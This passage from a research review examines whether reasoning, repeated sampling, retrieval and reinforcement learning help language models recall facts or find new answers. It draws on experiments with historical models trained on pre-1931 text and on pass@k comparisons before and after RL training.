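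Related facts can also mislead the model if it makes them up. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between samples for the same question.

### Why longer reasoning may not help

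Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, varying the amount of reasoning. Most models didn't become consistently more accurate with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed.

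Several models gave more wrong answers with longer reasoning. The researchers had told most of the models to say "I don't know" when unsure. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, it first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honor in 2005, then invented supporting details and expressed fair confidence in the date, which was wrong.

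The studies are largely compatible because they make different comparisons. *Thinking to Recall* compares reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues compare longer with shorter reasoning. They note that turning reasoning on can still help, but that the benefit of adding more levels off. This fits the decline with very long meaningless text. Zhao and colleagues also measure the accuracy of single answers, which can stay flat while coverage rises.

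Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit for facts that can't be inferred from anything else. If a question has m equally likely answers, and the model contains I bits of information about which is right, then without outside information

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

With a million possible answers and no information about the right one, the chance of error is at least 95%. With 10 bits of information, it is at least 45%. More reasoning or sampling, including best-of-N, can't overcome this limit unless the scorer has outside information. But the limit can't explain the flat results by itself, because the experiments didn't measure how much information the models had about each answer. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that strong models often have the information but fail to use it.

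### What each remedy can repair

More samples help when a model sometimes produces the right answer and a scorer can recognize it. For factual questions, though, a source that can confirm the answer usually contains it, so a system could look it up there instead of sampling repeatedly.

Reasoning can help a model recall some stored facts it would otherwise miss, including some that it fails to produce in many samples without reasoning. Longer reasoning helps little once the model has had enough room to recall related facts, and it may make the model more likely to guess.

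Retrieval can supply both facts the model lacks and facts it has stored but can't recall, if the search finds a useful source. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. With a search tool, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

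Web search can also improve selection among samples. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web access to check the facts stated in each sample's reasoning. Keeping only samples whose stated facts were all correct would have raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

Reinforcement learning can make stored facts easier to recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct short answers given without reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't learn the test answers during training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Majority voting among 32 samples from the original models gave only small gains.

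The training corrected the answers to 6–13% of the failed questions whose correct answer had not appeared in 128 samples from the original model. The original model might still have been able to produce these answers, because 128 failures are compatible with a p of up to 2.3%. With 256 samples, the original models could usually produce the facts that training had made easier to recall. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly made existing answers more probable rather than adding new facts.

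This kind of training also needs some correct samples to reward. It brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the original models answered only about 4–5% of the questions correctly. If a model lacks a fact entirely, it needs either a source in the prompt or training on text that states the fact or lets the model infer it.

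## Models trained without the relevant text

Tests of factual recall usually leave some doubt about whether the model's training text contained the answer. Researchers who choose the training text know what they tried to leave out, so their models are the most direct test of what sampling can do without the relevant knowledge.

Modern models are poor subjects for such tests because their training data describes the discoveries they would have to repeat. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick out the reinterpretation from two rival scientific explanations, across five episodes. It did far better than chance when the explanations kept their usual names, but no better than chance overall when the researchers renamed everything, except on relativity, where a well-known formula revealed the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026)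 reports that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

### Facts that are missing from the training text

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, studied nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public. They took questions from Natural Questions and from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved 100 of the 97 million web documents used for pretraining, searched them for the exact answer, and had a language model judge whether the surrounding text answered the question. About two thirds of the Natural Questions set and 71% of SQuAD passed both checks.

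These are the shares of questions that a 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model answered correctly:

| Question set | Answer not found in training text | Answer found | Answer found and shown in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.8% | 19.6% | 46.8% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 11.4% | 46.5% |

The few correct answers in the first column could be guesses or inferences. The search could also have missed a relevant document outside the 100 it retrieved. Gu and colleagues didn't measure coverage, so the results don't show how many more of these questions repeated sampling would answer.

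When the answer was present, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in one to five. Frequency may not explain the whole difference, because common answers are also better guesses. Putting the relevant passage in the prompt reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered at most 0.5% of questions correctly even when the answer was in their training text. With the passage in the prompt, they still got less than 3% right. A very small model's failure is therefore weak evidence about what its training text contained.

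### A model from 1930 that writes Python

Leaving a whole field of knowledge out of a model's training data tests more than recall. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and training compute on modern web pages, some of which contain code.

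They then gave the Python problems in HumanEval to a series of such pairs trained with different amounts of compute. Each prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. The scale of the pass@100 chart ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. The pre-1931 models did far worse, but their coverage rose slowly and steadily as training compute increased from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations.

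All the correct programs from the pre-1931 models were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the problem included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and asked for a function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

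The prompt supplied nearly all the Python in that answer, including the commands that turn letters into numbers and the operation that wraps the alphabet around. The model only had to change the sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that it understood inverse functions, which is plausible because people were decoding ciphers long before 1930. But one success within 100 attempts is weak evidence of that, because a model that made this change in only 3% of its attempts, for whatever reason, would have a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

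The experiment therefore tests whether a model can derive a program from examples and older knowledge, not whether sampling can produce Python from nothing. Without any Python to copy, the model would have to guess every keyword and symbol, and p would be tiny.

#### Later text that slips through

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through documents with the wrong date, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

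Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe another way later text can enter the training data in *A Language Model from 1913*. A library may date a journal by its first volume, so a filter that uses this date lets in volumes printed decades later. They traced the knowledge their model, TypewriterLM, had of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such a source.

They also asked several historical models about events before and after their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie gave correct details for 0.9% of 1,025 later events, but never with the right year. This suggests that little information from after the cutoff leaked into its training data. However, talkie gave both correct details and the right year for only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, so the test could miss leaked information that it had stored but couldn't recall. Leaked history would hardly help a model write Python,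 but a filter that let through text about the United Nations might also have let through some modern writing about computers.

### Training the same model to fix software

A developer who posts as ricdomolm fine-tuned both talkie and its web twin on 100,000 records of an AI agent working on software issues. The model cards, ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder* and ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*, give results on 446 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per issue in each run:

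| Starting model | Issues solved in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, trained on pre-1931 text | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Twin, trained on web text | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The average difference is less than six issues per run, and with so few runs it could be chance. Both scores are also close to zero, so the test is a poor measure of how the models differ. For comparison, the coding agent DeepSWE-Preview solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue.

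Fixing a real software issue usually takes more than changing one character in an example. The fine-tuned 1930 model fixed such issues in about one in 22 attempts, while the original models had produced only very simple programs, even with 100 samples per problem. This suggests that training supplied skills that sampling had not.

The amount of new text was probably small. In a similar project, *mini-coder*, 400,000 such records contained about 5.5 billion tokens. At the same average length, 100,000 records would contain about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the size of talkie's original training text.

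The HumanEval and SWE-bench results aren't directly comparable, however, because the problems and prompts differ, and a software agent can run commands and respond to the output, while each HumanEval attempt is a single piece of text. A fair test would run talkie on the same problems before and after fine-tuning, with the same tools and number of samples. It would also help to know how many issues the fine-tuned models could solve with 100 attempts.

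### Small models and scanned text

A historical model can fail because it is weak in general, regardless of its training cutoff. No digital text existed in 1930, so software has to transcribe scanned pages, often with many errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

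Models limited to historical text also have less to train on. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, and a related model with a 1905 cutoff was trained on about 40 billion, according to its model card (mhla, *GPT-1905*). Luo and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of several models on recall of events before their cutoffs, and pretrained versions on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

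| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | not tested | 51.6% |

Part of the gap comes from the wording of modern tests. Rewriting a set of common-sense questions in older English raised GPT-1900's score from 32.3% to 36.0% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 66.2% to 54.0%. The twin comparison avoids the problem of unequal training compute, but scanning errors and unfamiliar language still affect it.

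### Rediscovering physics from text before 1900

GPT-1900 comes from Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He wanted to see whether a model trained on text from before 1900 could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. The stricter version of his pipeline has four stages, listed in mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*:

1. Pretrain a model only on text from before 1900.
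2. Continue training on physics texts from the same period, going through them five times.
3. Fine-tune the model to follow instructions.
4. Use reinforcement learning on discovery tasks.

Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which helped him develop general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news article based on a feature in *Nature*, reports that most attempts failed. The model often imitated the language of old physics texts without following the relationships between the phenomena. In one of its better answers, it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.

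That answer falls short of a rediscovery. Einstein's theory also gives the energy of each quantum, which lets physicists test it, and the idea that light consists of particles goes back at least to Newton. Picking out this answer as the promising one also requires knowledge of modern physics. Reading many outputs and keeping the best is a form of best-of-N, and here the reader supplies knowledge that the model's training text lacked.

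Later knowledge could have entered in other ways too. According to the model card, the project's standard pretrained model, unlike the stricter one, was trained on some text from after 1900. Luo and colleagues note that modern language models wrote the answers used to fine-tune GPT-1900. The elevator prompt reveals an important step toward general relativity. Reinforcement learning could add more, because rewarding answers for approaching relativity requires knowing the theory. The card doesn't explain how rewards were assigned.

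GPT-1900 also did no better than guessing on school science questions, so its failures don't show that the pre-1900 literature was insufficient. A much stronger model might derive far more from the same text.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He presented this as a test of general AI.

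*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that a language model could not have come up with Einstein's theory. Einstein had too little data to infer the theory from observed patterns, and he couldn't deduce its basic assumptions because they were the starting point for any deduction. He had to propose a new explanation, which philosophers call abduction. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly work out the consequences if given Einstein's assumptions, but considers it structurally unable to come up with them.

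Without truncation, p can't be exactly zero, so the practical questions are how small it is and whether a scorer without hindsight could recognize the right theory. At least one suitable check was available in 1911, because astronomers in the 19th century had measured a small drift in Mercury's orbit that general relativity explains.

张 describes an experiment that gives some support to Zahavy's doubts. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained an AI model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them. But a model trained only on orbits lacks the physics and mathematics that a 1911 language model could learn from text.

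Existing historical models can't settle the question because they are small. Talkie and TypewriterLM also learned mainly from English text, while Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT, but such a model would still be far weaker than current ones.

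### Changing the training data and the number of samples

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B on known materials, then asked for the formulas of materials that a database first listed after both models' cutoffs. Each prompt gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition removed. The model had to work out the exact formula from this information, so the task was more derivation than discovery from scratch. Papers could also have described some of these materials before the database listed them.

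The researchers kept the number of training examples fixed but varied how many came from a combination of elements that appeared only once. Drawing 16 samples instead of one raised the success rate substantially, but at both sample counts, models trained on more of these one-off examples found more new materials. This also held when every training set contained the same number of different combinations, so variety alone can't explain the difference.

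Their theory starts from an old statistical result, which says that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. Call this share μ. If a model generates statements without a prompt, then under the theory's assumptions the expected probability of a true new statement is at most about

β × (μ + calibration error)

Here β is the highest probability that any plausible new statement is true, and calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies. The bound as written here leaves out a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If μ is 20%, β is 50% and the model is perfectly calibrated, at most about 10% of its statements can be discoveries.

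Some of the new statements a model produces are false. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model produces an average of one false candidate per discovery. In a test on held-out materials from the original database, with 16 samples per problem, discoveries and false answers both increased with the share of one-off examples.

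## Comparisons before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers instead of giving it new text to imitate. Comparing coverage before and after this training can therefore show whether the model now gives answers it almost never gave before, or only gives familiar answers more often.

### How reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works

Developers use this kind of training to improve models at mathematics and programming. It repeats four steps:

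1. Draw a group of answers to each training problem, often 8 or 16.
2. Have a checker score each answer, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
3. Compare each score with the average of its group.
4. Adjust the weights to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, scores a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets a training weight of 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

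A problem with a very small p therefore rarely contributes to training, even with large groups:

| p | Chance that 64 attempts include a success | Average number of batches until one does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.4% | 2.1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.064% | 1,563 |

If a training run draws 64 answers to each problem on 20 occasions, it will almost certainly find a correct answer to a problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, but has only a 1.3% chance of finding one where p = 0.00001.

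This is the main reason to expect a ceiling, but the ceiling isn't strict. The model uses the same weights for all problems, so training on an easier problem can raise p on a harder one. Some algorithms also penalize every wrong answer, even when the whole group is wrong, which shifts probability toward answers the model hasn't yet tried.

### Coverage before and after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they mainly used pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. For programming and image questions, the starting models had already been through some fine-tuning. The largest k was 128 on benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH-500,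 and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, two small sets of competition problems.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one sample, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 samples per problem. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the pretrained model also solved.

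Longer training widened the gap. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, another competition benchmark:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

However, the original model doesn't always score higher at large k. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same problems, three of the trained models scored slightly above the original's 69.1%. On MATH-500, all six scored above the original. In these experiments, training greatly improved single-answer accuracy, but moderate training hardly changed pass@256.

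Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the original models' distributions. As evidence, they show that a pretrained model gives fairly high probability to its trained version's solutions, but they tested only two problems. Almost any text has some probability under a model, so it is more useful to know that the original models often reach correct answers within 128 or 1,024 samples.

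Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model raised coverage at every k tested. This form of distillation can add knowledge because the solutions come from outside the model.

### Objections to the comparison

#### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

Pass@k on mathematics counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore required at least one of k samples to have both a correct answer and sound reasoning. They compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution's reasoning several times.

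The pretrained model caught up with the model trained with reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 and 2025 by the ordinary measure, but the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 by the stricter one. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the pretrained model's training cutoff. The trained model's advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

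Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand and found fewer faults. Excluding one unclear case, their pretrained model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six hard AIME24 problems it solved. The trained model did so for four of six. These samples are small, but Wen and colleagues' judge can also make mistakes, and it rejects incomplete reasoning, which could count against a model that skips steps it could have written out.

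Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the correct answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 10% of the time. The average score is 0.26. Sound solutions score 0.64 above this on average and unsound ones 0.16 below, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. Their proof requires groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover problems on which every attempt fails.

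#### Guessing

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random would answer 64% of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 samples. A pretrained model could therefore catch up at large k partly because its guesses are more varied, while the trained model keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses as the explanation by removing AIME24 problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning. The original model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. They found the same pattern on programming problems, where guessing a whole program that passes the tests is nearly impossible.

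Other programming results suggest the opposite. Wen and colleagues report that AceReason-Nemotron's developers found their trained model kept its lead at k up to 1,024. The gap was particularly persistent on one version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that coverage curves differ in shape between tasks. Guessing probably explains some of the mathematics results, but it can't explain why the programming results disagree.

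#### Training that was too short

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier experiments often trained on only one subject and may have stopped before the models had explored enough. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites letter-shape puzzles as a case where ProRL's prolonged training expanded what a model could solve. Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also acknowledges some loss in pass@k.

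More training steps alone don't seem to raise pass@256, which fell steadily as training continued in Yue and colleagues' experiments. ProRL's more varied tasks may matter as much as its longer training, and a fair test would change only one of these at a time.

### Gains and losses on individual problems

A model can solve new problems even when its average score stays flat or falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model began to solve some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems it had solved before.

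Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The researchers explain this with the coverage formula. If one of eight samples solves a problem, p is probably about 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve its coverage but keeps concentrating probability on a few solutions.

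They then trained only on problems with no success in the current group of eight, making the sampled wrong answers less probable. This raised pass@256 above the original model's level on harder benchmarks, so a model can learn something useful from groups in which every answer is wrong. The gain doesn't show that any problem started with p = 0, because 256 failures are compatible with p as high as 1.2%. A second set of 256 samples from the original model might also have solved some of the problems.

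In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou reports results from three GRPO runs starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Average pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about the same size as the typical difference between runs.

Zhou attributes the losses mainly to problems that the model solves in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. At a 1% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Training on other problems changes the shared weights and can make the rare correct answers even rarer. Keeping the model close to its original distribution on problems it failed in all eight attempts raised average pass@256 to 73.0%.

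The diagnosis is plausible, but the data have problems. Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 figures for the original model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, although the reported training settings differ, so the results can't safely count as an independent replication. Zhou also reports an average of 654 lost problems in the range where losses should concentrate, but only 201 overall, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

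### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning mainly makes already probable answers more probable, a different sampling method might achieve the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete answer with probability proportional to

P(y | x)^α

They used α = 4, which makes the most probable answers much more dominant. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose that one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. The table compares a temperature of 0.5 with power sampling at α = 2:

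| Answer | Original | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opening, only answer | 40% | 31% | 47% |
| Second opening, answer 1 | 30% | 35% | 26% |
| Second opening, answer 2 | 30% | 35% | 26% |

Low temperature favors the second opening because it is more probable in total. Power sampling favors the most probable complete answer.

Computing these probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes 192 tokens, then picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. It keeps or rejects the rewrite based on the model's probabilities for both versions. After ten attempts, it adds another block of tokens and repeats these steps. On MATH-500, this generates about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer.

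These are single-answer results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and GPQA, and beat it on HumanEval, where the training on mathematics helped less. But low temperature alone achieved about two thirds of reinforcement learning's improvement on MATH-500, so comparing power sampling only with ordinary sampling overstates its importance.

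The result also doesn't carry over well to harder problems, because sharpening helps when the correct answer is already fairly probable, and on hard problems it often isn't. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-sample accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling brought no consistent gain. With power sampling, more answers ended in repetition or never reached a final answer. Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

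Methods that use less compute may achieve much of what power sampling does. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Talwar and colleagues in which best-of-N recovered most of power sampling's gains.

#### How few tokens make the difference

Zhang and colleagues also had the original model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's choice at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models preferred different next tokens. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-sample accuracy. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

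| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 67.5% |

These figures come from a separate, larger run, so pass@1 differs slightly from the numbers above. The original and trained models are level at k = 256, as in many of Yue and colleagues' experiments. The combination clearly beats the trained model, but its lead over the original could be due to chance. It also has to run both models for every token. The original model evidently had most of what it needed to write correct solutions, and a small number of choices from training made those solutions much more likely.

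### Learning tasks that begin with no successes

To find out whether reinforcement learning can do more than this, Sun and colleagues created DELTA, a set of programming tasks, some of which use a new language based on the puzzle game Manufactoria. In one family of tasks, the model must write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given pattern of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test problems in this family with 128 samples each. That is 12,800 failures, so the average p was probably below 0.023%.

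Pass-or-fail training made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Fully correct programs remained below 1% of samples, but there were enough of them to make pass-or-fail rewards useful. After about 450 further steps with little visible improvement, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Each step used 768 programs, so the model wrote roughly 346,000 during that slow phase. The partial scores had made successful programs frequent enough to appear during training. The same approach failed on a harder family of Manufactoria tasks, where partial scores rose slightly but no program passed every test.

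Training on other tasks first also worked, but only when they were related. Training the model to match color patterns prepared it for the original family, but training it to treat colors as binary numbers did not, although those tasks were about equally difficult.

#### Combining skills and acquiring knowledge

DELTA is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure that the original model almost never carries out. It is not evidence that training can supply facts the model was never given, because the prompt explains the new language's rules and gives an example. The model can derive the programs from these, and partial scores guide it toward them.

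In another part of DELTA, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained it separately on skills such as handling gravity and moving containers, then tested it on new problems that combined them. Its success rate on several combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different approach, such as finding perfectly repeating paths.

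Mazes show a similar pattern. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images and text never solved mazes with at least five steps and two turns, even with 1,024 samples. After training, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. Longer routes plausibly combine moves that the model could already make in shorter ones.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also controls the pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but only on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining. It produced no gain on tasks that pretraining had already covered or on tasks too far beyond it. Adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning helped on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. These results support the view that reinforcement learning extends existing skills, and that a model needs suitable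 earlier training before it can combine them.

Reinforcement learning could also store a missing fact in the weights, but only after the model guessed it and the checker confirmed the guess. With 64 random guesses per batch, the first correct guess would take about 156 batches on average for a four-digit code and about 16 billion for a twelve-digit one.

### The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026

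In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. METR had already judged in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) that AI was probably speeding up mathematics, while noting that the value of its contributions is hard to measure. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find solutions to a group of open problems at roughly $2,000. These results show that solutions to open problems can be derivable answers, but not that sampling a fixed pretrained model would have found them. Reinforcement learning, tools and repeated revision of partial proofs can all raise the chance of success. To separate these effects, researchers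 would have to give the pretrained model behind each system the same problems and token budget.
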